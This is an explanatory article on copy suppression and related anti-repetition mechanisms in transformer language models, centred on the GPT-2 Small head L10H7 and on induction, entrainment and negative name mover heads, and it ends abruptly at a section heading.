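# Copy suppression and anti-repetition mechanisms inside transformer language models

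## How a language model copies from its context

Copy suppression is a mechanism in transformer language models in which one part of the network lowers the probability of a word that already appears in the text and that other parts are about to repeat. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) described it in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. Suppression acts on copying that earlier layers have begun, so to explain it, we first need to know how a model copies and why training produces copying.

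### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as typical fragments. For every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2) the network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

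p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Since the probabilities add up to one, lowering one token's logit makes every other token more probable.

Training compares these probabilities with real text. The cross-entropy loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident wrong guess leaves little probability for the right token, so the loss is high. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over billions of tokens.

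McDougall and colleagues use the prompt "All's fair in love and". The proverb ends with "war", but naive copying would predict "love". As an illustration with invented numbers, if the only possible tokens are "love", "war" and "peace", with logits of 3, 2 and 0, softmax gives "love" 71 percent and "war" 26 percent, and the loss on "war" is 1.35 nats. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" raises the probability of "war" to 67 percent and lowers the loss to 0.41 nats, even though the logit of "war" is unchanged.

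### The residual stream and the attention head

At each token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Every layer then contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum:

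h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Components can only add to the residual stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per token, converts the stream into logits. The more closely the stream aligns with a token's vector, the higher that token's logit.

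An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head has two largely separate parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head reads. The current position produces a query vector, every position up to and including it produces a key vector, and a softmax over the query-key dot products gives each position a weight. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes. It transforms the residual stream at each source position into a vector, and the head adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the residual stream at the current position. The machine-learning blogger McCormick (2025) finds it clearest to apply the weights last, so that attention only scales the vector already computed for each source position.

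Because of this separation, two heads can attend to the same earlier word, and one can write a vector that raises the word's logit while the other writes a vector that lowers it.

### Reading a model from the inside

Researchers can inspect the residual stream partway through the model because it is a sum. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate stream, as though the remaining layers did not exist, to show which tokens score highest so far. McDougall and colleagues credit the technique to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. They use it to show that "love" is already a strong candidate at the word "and", before the head that suppresses it acts. The reading is rough in early layers, since the stream may hold information in a form that the unembedding does not decode.

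Mean ablation measures what a component contributes to a model's predictions. The experimenter replaces the component's output with its average over many texts, which removes whatever was specific to the current text, and compares the predictions before and after. If this makes "love" more probable after "and", the component had been suppressing "love". Setting the output to zero is cruder because it also removes the constant part of the output, which later layers may depend on, and so can harm the predictions for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

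A head can affect the prediction by two routes. Its output passes straight along the stream to the unembedding, and later heads and MLPs also read that output and change their own. The direct effect counts the first route alone. To find it, one multiplies the head's output by the unembedding vector for "love", which gives the amount the head added to or took from that logit. (Transformers also rescale the stream before they unembed it. For a fixed text, Barez and colleagues note, this comes close to multiplying every contribution by the same factor.)

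### The induction circuit

Induction heads perform the best understood form of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases cannot help. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises its logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such heads promote "sat on the mat".

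In a sequence A B ... A, the circuit that copies B after the second A needs two heads in different layers. When the model processes B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and adds information about A to the residual stream, so the position now encodes both B and the token before it. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from A and compares it with the previous-token information at every earlier position. The information at B matches, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit writes a vector that raises the logit of B. The identity of B plays almost no part in the matching, so the same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

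One layer is not enough, because B and the second A initially have no information in common. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, illustrate this with a two-layer toy transformer that has one head per layer and no MLPs, trained to recall which label went with which item. They could read the circuit from the trained weights. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second attends to the token that carries the matching trace, and the output layer passes on what the second retrieved. For a simplified version, they proved that training from zero weights moves through only 19 dimensions of the parameter space. Three of these grew large, one for each step of the circuit, and the induction head formed just as readily when they allowed only those three to change.

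Olsson and colleagues had tested the same requirement by building the previous-token step into the architecture. Their ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, but one-layer models did form them when each position's key could mix in the key of the position before it.

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 may use a second mechanism, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which again raises the logit for B.

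Induction heads are a subset of the heads that copy, and some induction heads do more than literal copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test and also match the next word of a French translation to the corresponding word in the English sentence.

### Why copying pays

Names, technical terms and whole phrases recur in text, so a model that has read the first half of a document can use it to predict the second. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Once induction heads have formed, the loss is about 0.4 nats lower on the 500th token, which means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, as a geometric average. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of this advantage disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They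 did not run this test on large models, so the evidence there is correlational.

Single words also recur, with or without the phrase around them. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions (2023)* reports word counts from an English Wikipedia corpus of more than 5.7 billion tokens, split into windows of 1,024 tokens. The more often a word had occurred in a window, the more likely it was to come next, and the paper infers that models learn to reinforce repeated tokens by fitting such text. Some of the rise could come from word frequency, since only common words reach high counts in so short a window. But some rise is to be expected, because an encyclopaedia article that has mentioned Beijing once will probably mention it again.

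The word "and" occurs only once in "All's fair in love and", so an induction head that matches literal tokens has no earlier "and" to match and would not promote "love". The model must therefore have some looser form of copying available. McDougall and colleagues attribute the naive prediction of "love" to components in earlier layers, but they don't say that these must be induction heads.

### Contextual entrainment

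Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, described such a form and named it contextual entrainment: a model gives a higher logit to any token that has appeared in its context, whether or not the token is relevant. Induction needs the prefix A to come round again. Entrainment needs only that the token has occurred. (The name implies no link to entrainment in brains or in conversation, as its inventors take care to say.)

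Their experiment puts a short context in front of a factual question and compares the logits with those for the question alone. For a question about what colour mangoes are inside, the context may be a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa), or a single random word such as "Promotion". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the logit of the context word rose every time, even for the random word. The models normally give these tokens probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The context could multiply that by 10 to 100, equivalent to a rise of roughly 2.3 to 4.6 in the logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The size of the effect also depended on meaning, with a false context (such as bananas being green inside) raising its word more than a true one did.

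Niu and colleagues then searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads responsible, using an optimisation that looks for the combination of heads whose removal most favours the correct answer over the distracting token from the context. For questions about capital cities, it chose 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. On held-out questions, the context raised the distracting token's average rank from about 1,757 to 38. With the 36 heads set to zero, the context raised it only to about 1,290. The search was designed to find heads with this effect, and it returned a different set for each type of question, so "entrainment heads" are better understood as the heads that carry copying in a given task than as a fixed part of the model.

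Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences and to 26 models. Across six models from three families, including a sentence in the prompt raised its log-probability as a continuation by about 2 nats per token, or a factor of more than seven in probability. Part of that gain is probably ordinary induction, because each word after the first is scored with the sentence's earlier words before it, and the same sequence has already appeared in the prompt.

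Larger models copy some things from their context less than smaller models do, and other things more. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the logit boost for a random context word rose from 0.82 to 1.97, while the boost for a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30. In the false-answer condition, the context reads "The capital of Germany is Munich" and the question repeats that sentence up to the last word, so an induction head would complete it with "Munich". The larger models evidently have something that counteracts copying when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

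For true statements on a related subject, the boost also fell with size, from 7.06 to 3.90, and Liu and Chu's sentence-level test likewise found that entrainment to true statements shrank as models grew. The effect is undisputed at every size, but the two papers' results differ for false statements, where Liu and Chu saw entrainment increase slightly with size. The papers used different models, and one measured the logit of a single answer word while the other averaged over a sentence. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

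### Where copying goes wrong

Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* over the period of training when induction heads form. The loss on "leys", the last token of "The Dursleys", dropped sharply because the name had appeared earlier in the text. Although the model improved on average, its loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley" and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

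A model can make many more errors when its context contains a wrong answer that it could copy. Liu and Chu asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and got 79.4 percent right answers. Accuracy fell to 44.7 percent when a true statement about something else came before the question (for example, that Paris is part of France before a question about Tokyo), and to 22.4 percent when the statement was a false one about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version did much better, scoring 73.0 percent with the true statement and 55.3 percent with the false one. When a model writes at length, its own output also becomes context, and it can get stuck in a loop of copying itself.

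Weakening every copying head would help with "Potter" and "war", but it would also lower the probability of "leys" and the other words that do recur. To lower the loss in both cases, a model needs a way to undo the boost to a particular word where copying it is likely to be wrong.

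## Copy suppression in one attention head of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, both numbered from zero. L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer, where the residual stream already holds a fairly definite prediction of the next token. Earlier studies had found heads of this kind on narrow, artificial tasks, where they seemed to push the model towards the wrong answer. McDougall and colleagues wanted an explanation of L10H7 that also held on ordinary text like GPT-2's training data.

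### Three steps from "love" to "war"

They define copy suppression by three steps:

1. Prior copying: components in earlier layers predict a next token that already appears in the context.
2. Attention: a later head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. Suppression: the head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

In the prompt "All's fair in love and", the residual stream at "and" already has a strong component along the unembedding vector for "love" when it reaches layer 10. L10H7 forms its query from this stream. The key at "love" matches this query best, so the head attends to "love". Its OV circuit then adds to the stream a vector that points away from the unembedding vector for "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for "war". Without L10H7, the model continues the phrase with a second "love".

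L10H7 can do this without information about the proverb or the word "war", because it only subtracts from what earlier layers predict. It has little effect on words in the text that those layers do not predict. The prompt also contains "fair", for example, but earlier layers do not predict "fair" after "and", so the head's query does not match the key for "fair". Copy suppression therefore differs from a flat penalty on every word used so far.

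McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, to test whether the three steps occur in real text. They mean-ablated the head to find the 5 percent of predictions it had helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. They then checked a sample of these predictions for all three steps. The repeated token had to be among the ten most likely next tokens on the logit lens just before L10H7 acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. Eighty percent of the sample met all three conditions.

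In one of their examples, a passage about a tourist area in Beijing continues with "A university in". The earlier layers predict "Beijing" again, L10H7 lowers that prediction, and the actual next word is "Northeastern". In another, about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the model is about to repeat "Adobe" where the text has "passwords".

The sample comes from the cases where the head helped most, so it doesn't show what the head does the rest of the time. The gains are also small for the model as a whole. Removing the head's direct effect raises the average loss by about 0.010 nats, on a loss of about 3.03. Removing only its influence through later components raises the loss by 0.0016. Because the direct effect is much larger, McDougall and colleagues could concentrate on what the head adds to the logits and mostly leave out the later components.

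### What the head writes

A head's weights are fixed after training, so one can ask what L10H7 would do with any token in the vocabulary without running the model on a text. Suppose that the head puts all its attention on one position, and that this position carries information about a single token. The head's effect on the logits then depends only on which token it is, and the whole set of effects fits into one matrix:

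W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

From right to left, the terms are the embedding matrix W_E, the first layer's MLP (MLP0), the head's OV matrix W_OV and the unembedding matrix W_U. The result is a matrix with about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. Each column corresponds to a token the head might attend to and lists how much the head would then add to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal entry is the effect on the attended token's own logit. Diagonal entries are large and positive for a head that copies, and large and negative for a head that suppresses what it attends to.

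The diagonal entry of L10H7's matrix is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70 percent of tokens, compared with about 0.02 percent expected by chance. It is in the lowest 5 percent of its column for 98.86 percent of tokens.

The formula includes the first MLP, rather than using the raw embeddings directly, because earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found that later components rely more on this MLP's output than on the embedding to identify the token at a position. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP had added its output, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They call a token's vector after this MLP its effective embedding. They compute it with attention to other positions switched off, so it depends only on that token.

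The matrix treats all vocabulary tokens equally, however rare they are. It also assumes that each position holds information about only one token, which is rarely true by layer 10. A test on OpenWebText avoids both simplifications. McDougall and colleagues collected the cases in which L10H7 gave an earlier token more than 10 percent of its attention, and measured the head's direct effect on the logits. In 78.24 percent of these cases, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. This is slightly below the figure from the weights, but the head clearly behaves on real text much as its weights suggest.

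Most of the exceptions are function words. The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in", "to" and "a". By a looser criterion than the top ten, 3,724 tokens, about 7 percent of the vocabulary, are not suppressed. A random sample of these contained many connectives and hardly any nouns.

There may be little for the head to suppress when the earlier token is a function word. An earlier "of" gives almost no evidence about whether the next word is "of", so earlier layers have no reason to copy it as they do a name like "Beijing". Function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token in GPT-2 Small, which may keep the model from predicting them with much confidence. McDougall and colleagues find the exception compatible with each of their theories about why such heads form, so it doesn't favor any of them.

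### Where the head attends

A matching calculation for the QK circuit tests the second step. The query is now the unembedding vector of a single token, as though the residual stream held a confident prediction of that token and nothing else. The key is the effective embedding of a token in the context:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Each row of the matrix represents a predicted token, each column represents a token that might appear in the text, and each entry is the attention score for that pair. The diagonal entries are the scores for pairs where the two tokens are the same. In 95.72 percent of rows, the diagonal entry is the largest. For example, when the model predicts "love" and can attend to any token in the vocabulary, "love" itself gets the highest score.

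A head that attended to earlier copies of the current token would also have a strong diagonal in this calculation, even if its attention didn't depend on predictions. This is because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector that represents "love" as an input closely resembles the vector that scores "love" as an output.

McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with embeddings on both sides, so that the query represented a token the model had just read instead of one it was about to predict. If L10H7 merely matched similar vectors, the diagonal should have become stronger, because the query and the key could now be the same vector. Instead, it became weaker. The median rank of the diagonal entry in its row was 1 when the query represented a predicted token, but between 64 and 79 when the query was an embedding, depending on which version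 of the embedding they used.

The same calculation gives the opposite pattern for L3H0, a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. Its diagonal entries had a median rank of 2 with embeddings as queries and about 1,900 with unembedding vectors. The calculation therefore distinguishes attention to copies of the current token from attention to copies of the predicted token, and it places L10H7 in the second group. L10H7 may still do some matching on the current token, since a rank of 64 among 50,000 candidates is far better than chance.

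### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weight calculations describe idealised inputs. To estimate how much of the head's real behaviour they cover, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that deletes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. A small change would mean that the deleted parts mattered little.

The copy-suppression-preserving ablation cuts down the weighted sum of source-token vectors that the head writes, and does so in two ways:

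- The OV part projects the vector from each source token onto that token's own unembedding vector and keeps the result only if it is negative. The head can still lower the logit of the word it attends to, but it can no longer write in any other direction.
- The QK part ranks the source tokens by how probable the logit lens makes them at the current position. It keeps the vectors from the top 5 percent and replaces all the others with their averages.

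At "and" in the proverb, "love" ranks high enough to be kept because earlier layers predict it strongly. The only part of L10H7's output that remains at that position is the component of the vector from "love" that points opposite the unembedding vector for "love".

The yardstick is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If p(i) is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and q(i) the probability after an ablation, then

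D = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i)), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

D is zero when the ablation has changed nothing. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText twice, once for the preserving ablation and once for a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect, and combined the two averages:

effect explained = 1 − (average D under the preserving ablation / average D under mean ablation).

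In a made-up example, if removing the head's whole direct effect changes the predictions by 0.010 on average, and the preserving ablation changes them by 0.002, the preserved part explains 80 percent of what the head does.

The result for L10H7 is 76.9 percent. It is 81.1 percent with only the OV part of the ablation and 95.2 percent with only the QK part. The result rises with the size of the head's effect, reaching 88.1 percent for the 1 percent of predictions that mean ablation changes most. Because the formula divides one average by another, predictions that the head changes a lot count for more in the overall result than the many it barely changes.

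Discarding the source tokens that earlier layers do not predict removes about 5 percent of the head's effect, so nearly all of the effect comes from tokens those layers do predict. Restricting the head's output to the attended token's own unembedding vector removes about 19 percent, so L10H7 must also affect the logits of other tokens.

### Related forms of a word

Some of that remainder falls on words closely related to the attended word. In 42.00 percent of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined on real text, the attended token was among the ten that L10H7 suppressed most, but was not the most suppressed. They found that the most suppressed token in these cases was usually another form of the same word.

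They turned this into rules. Two tokens count as related if they differ in capitalisation, in a leading space or in number, if they share a root (as "drive", "driver" and "driving" do), or if one is a fragment that the tokenizer makes from the other. By these rules, the most suppressed token was a relative of the attended one in 90 percent of the cases. Four of their examples show how this works:

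| Text so far | Attended token | Form that L10H7 suppresses | Next token in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's private prisons ... the biggest private | prisons | prison | - |
| SteamVR (formerly known as OpenVR), Valve's alternate | VR | VR, with a leading space | reality |
| Berkeley to offer course ... university of | keley | Berkeley | California |
| Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully | Wrap | wrapping | sealing |

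A tokenizer does not link the different forms of a word. "Prison" and "prisons" are separate tokens, as are "prison" with and without a space before it, and "Berkeley" becomes "Ber" and "keley" when no space precedes it. If the head suppressed only the exact token, it would often miss the form that the earlier layers were about to produce.

Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so suppressing "prisons" also suppresses "prison" to some extent. The cosine similarity between the attended token and its more strongly suppressed relative averaged 0.520, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. McDougall and colleagues do not think this similarity explains the whole effect. A vector pointing exactly against "prisons" would normally lower "prisons" more than "prison", but in these cases L10H7 lowered the related token more.

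They suggest the name "semantic copy suppression" for a mechanism that covers all words related to a given word. "Semantic" is too strong, because all their rules concern spelling or word formation. These counts don't show whether an earlier "car" also leads L10H7 to suppress "automobile".

### Testing the 76.9 percent

If the preserving ablation specifically measures copy suppression, heads that do other things should score low. McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head in layers 9 to 11, which contain most of the heads with sizeable direct effects. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads scored above 50 percent.

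So a head can keep half of its effect under this ablation without having copy suppression as its main role. A likely reason is that KL divergence responds mostly to changes in tokens that already have a high probability, and the QK part of the ablation keeps exactly the source tokens that have one. A late head that acts mainly on likely words from the context would therefore lose little of its effect to the QK part, whatever it did to those words. L10H7's 76.9 percent should be compared with the scores of other heads rather than with zero, and it is good evidence for copy suppression because it is the highest.

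The figure also depends on the metric. If a head raises the probability of the correct token from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats, a large gain, but the KL divergence barely changes. McDougall and colleagues therefore recalculated the effect explained using loss instead of KL divergence. When they averaged the signed change in loss, so that improvements and deteriorations could cancel, the preserving ablation recovered 82 percent. When they averaged the absolute change, it recovered 45 percent.

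Copy suppression accounts for most of L10H7's contribution to the model's average performance, but less than half of its effect on the loss at individual tokens. Much of the shortfall comes from the many predictions on which the head is not very useful. In the 1 percent of cases with the largest changes in loss, copy suppression accounts for 73.3 percent of the absolute change.

McDougall and colleagues were surprised that L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also raise the loss on more than a quarter of predictions, and L8H10 and L9H5 raise it on the majority, although both lower it on average. A copy suppression head can hardly avoid doing some harm, because lowering the probability of a repeated token raises the loss whenever that token is correct. L10H7 is still useful because it lowers the loss by a large amount on a twentieth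 of predictions, which account for half of its benefit.

### What triggers the head

The 95.2 percent figure does not fully establish the second step of the definition. The QK part of the preserving ablation leaves the head's attention weights unchanged and removes only the sources that rank low in the model's predictions, so it would keep 50 tokens in a context of 1,000. This shows that L10H7 acts on tokens the model predicts, but something else in the residual stream that tends to accompany the prediction may draw the head's attention.

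In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention from the prediction alone. For each token in the context, they calculated a new attention score from only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector, and they left the OV circuit unchanged. If L10H7's attention depended only on the strength of the prediction, the head should have worked almost as before, but this version recovered 25 percent of the effect on KL divergence.

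They found that many of the worst failures involved proper nouns. The intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the restricted version did. To correct this, they let the query also draw on the unembedding vectors of related tokens, so that a prediction of "prison" could direct attention to "prisons". They also gave each token in the vocabulary its own scaling factor and offset for the attention score, which they learned from data and tested on separate text. Together, these changes raised the recovered share to 61 percent, a considerable improvement, though they required two fitted numbers for each of some 50,000 tokens.

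McDougall and colleagues conclude from the 61 percent that L10H7 clearly has other important functions. Their second conclusion is in some tension with this. They looked at the 57 predictions out of 6,000 on which the restricted head still departed furthest from the original, and in 39 of them the intact model attended most to a capitalised word. This suggested to them that the head was still performing copy suppression in these cases, and that their method had failed to detect when the head should do so.

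Some further evidence supports the second reading. The part of the query perpendicular to the unembedding vector also matters for attention, and it tends to matter on the same predictions as the part along the vector. If L10H7 had a separate reason for attending to a word, one part should often matter without the other, but this is uncommon. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the perpendicular part represents. One guess is that it carries information that accompanies copying, such as a sign that the predicted word is a name.

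The keys raise a similar but milder problem. On the predictions where the head was most useful, the two tokens it attended to most received an average attention of 0.21. Reducing their keys to the effective embedding lowered this by a median of 0.09. With a fuller key, computed by passing the token through every layer before L10H7 without the rest of the context, the median drop was 0.06. Even at layer 10, then, the head's attention seems to depend mostly on a source token's identity and less on information the token has gained from the surrounding text.

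The evidence for the head's output is therefore stronger than the evidence for its trigger. L10H7 lowers the logits of words it attends to, across nearly the whole vocabulary and on real text. It attends to words that earlier layers predict, but the strength of the prediction, at least as the logit lens measures it, only partly determines that attention.

### A check by another method

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same behaviour without starting from this head. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as "the next token is 'board' because it followed this word before". Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder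 on the attention output of every layer in GPT-2 Small, and in layer 10 about 16 features were active at a time.

Kissane and colleagues found some features that lower a particular token's logit when that token has appeared earlier in the text. To find which head produces a feature, they split the feature's direction into one slice per head and compared the slices' lengths. L10H7 contributed most to these suppressing features. This method differs from all those in McDougall and colleagues' paper, so the agreement between the two papers is some additional evidence of L10H7's role, although Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both.

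The check confirms that the behaviour exists and locates it in the same head, but it can't measure how much of what the head does is explained by that behaviour. Kissane and colleagues suspect that their autoencoders for the late layers miss some of the features of suppressing heads.

They also examined the ten most characteristic features of each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two different tasks. A late head with one main role would therefore be unusual. The estimate is still compatible with McDougall and colleagues' claim, since a head with a main role can also have lesser ones, and it makes the unexplained part of L10H7 less surprising.

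### From one head to a motif

The 2023 preprint by McDougall and colleagues was subtitled *Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head*, and its abstract presented a single head with "one main role across the entire training distribution". The version published in 2024 instead describes a motif in language model attention heads and explains one example, L10H7, in detail. Both versions report the same main figures. The later version adds tests on Llama-2, where heads of this kind exist but have weaker effects. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) has since identified heads in Pythia models that suppress a repeated name.

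A smaller change concerns the heads that scored above 50 percent. The preprint addressed those scores by citing the stricter query test, with its results of 25 and 61 percent. The published version no longer makes that connection and mentions continuing work on query tests that should separate L10H7 from other heads more clearly. Neither version reports the stricter test for any other head, so there is no baseline for the 61 percent.

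Both versions call 76.9 percent a lower bound on the share of L10H7's role that is copy suppression. This has some support, because the OV part of the ablation discards much of the head's effect on related forms of a word, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons", and that effect is copy suppression in any reasonable sense. But the other heads' scores show that the ablation also preserves other kinds of behaviour, so the true share could be higher or lower than 76.9 percent.

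McDougall and colleagues describe which word L10H7 will act on and in which direction it will push, but they leave open exactly when it suppresses a word and how strongly. Their account therefore does not predict whether "war" will overtake "love" in a new sentence or only come closer to it.

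## Negative heads, anti-induction heads and self-repair

Before McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression, other researchers had found heads of this kind in two artificial tasks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called L10H7 a negative name mover head because it lowers the logits of people's names. Olsson and colleagues found "anti-copying prefix search" heads, which attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and group both kinds as negative heads, meaning heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens.

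Other heads also respond to repeated words but don't lower any logit directly. Most of these types of head appear in the task that Wang and colleagues studied, so the task is useful for telling them apart.

### The name task

GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because the model has to pick the indirect object of "gave" (Mary) rather than its subject (John). Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name in 99.3 percent of them. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher and its probability was 49 percent.

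They traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which work in three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads provide the same information by attending to the token after the first "John".
2. At the end of the sentence, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Their output changes the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
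3. Three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to names and raise the logits of the names they attend to. Because the previous stage steers them away from "John", they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary".

The subject-inhibition heads therefore reduce attention, and "John" loses probability only because the name movers copy it less. Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals, one about where the first "John" stands and one about which name it is. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that each signal could be correct or reversed, and the name signal could also be random. The resulting logit difference was approximately

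2.31 · P + 0.99 · T.

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name. With both signals reversed, the model's output favored "John" by 3.16.

This part of the circuit depends on repetition, so a second mention of the correct name can cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the subject's name above the correct one in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. Inserting a sentence about the subject instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the increase.

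### Heads that lower the correct name

To find which heads act on the logits, Wang and colleagues ran the model on matching sentences with three unrelated names. They inserted each head's output from this run into the original run, but only along the route from that head to the logits. This removed the head's information about Mary and John without changing what other heads received from it. The lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank when they did this to the three name movers but grew when they did it to L10H7 and L11H10, so these two heads had been reducing the correct answer's lead.

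Both negative name mover heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but they write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues checked this by passing the residual stream at a name, taken after the first MLP, through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding. For each name mover, the name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the rate was 98 percent for the negative name movers and 12 percent for an average head.

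L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of "Mary" in particular. The name movers in layer 9 have already begun to copy "Mary" by layer 10, so L10H7 suppresses that prediction in the residual stream. The suppression is too weak to change the model's answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) mistakenly calls L10H7 a "subject suppressor" that lowers the logit of the subject, "John". One might expect this of an anti-repetition head, since "John" occurs twice.

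Some heads in other models do work against the repeated name. For three Pythia models, *Copying Before Suppression* reports the head whose replacement by its average output most weakened the preference for the correct name: L8H9 (160 million parameters), L12H12 (410 million) and L11H0 (1 billion). These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. Subject-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small attend to the same place, and removing one of them would also weaken the preference for the correct name. The Pythia heads may therefore be more like subject-inhibition heads than like L10H7, although both kinds could reasonably be called suppressors.

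### Anti-induction heads

Anti-induction heads came out of the study of induction heads, so researchers test for them with repeated sequences of random tokens. In a sequence A B ... A, an anti-induction head attends to B, as an induction head would, but lowers B's logit. In the *Harry Potter* example, where "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both earlier times, the head would make "Dursley" less likely after the third "Mrs" and leave more probability for "Potter".

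*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) uses "anti-induction" to mean copying a sequence backwards, so that A B C is followed by C B A. Sabry and Belz mixed short reversed sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, but the heads' backward-copying scores stayed near zero. These scores measure how well a head promotes tokens in reverse order, so the result is not evidence against heads that suppress repeated tokens.

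With that second meaning set aside, the types of head differ as follows:

| Head | What triggers it | Where it attends | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head | The current token has occurred before | The earlier copy of that token | Nothing directly; it passes on the position of the earlier copy |
| Subject-inhibition head | The subject's name has occurred twice | The second mention of the name | The name movers' attention to that name |
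| Negative name mover head | Earlier heads are copying a name | The name they are copying | The logit of that name |
| Anti-induction head | The current token has occurred before, followed by some token B | B | The logit of B |
| Copy suppression head | Earlier layers predict a token that is in the context | That token | The logit of that token |

The last three rows could describe the same head. If induction heads in earlier layers have raised the logit of B, a copy suppression head will attend to B and lower it. On a sequence of repeated random tokens, it will look like an anti-induction head, even if it never compares the current token with earlier ones.

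### A test across two tasks

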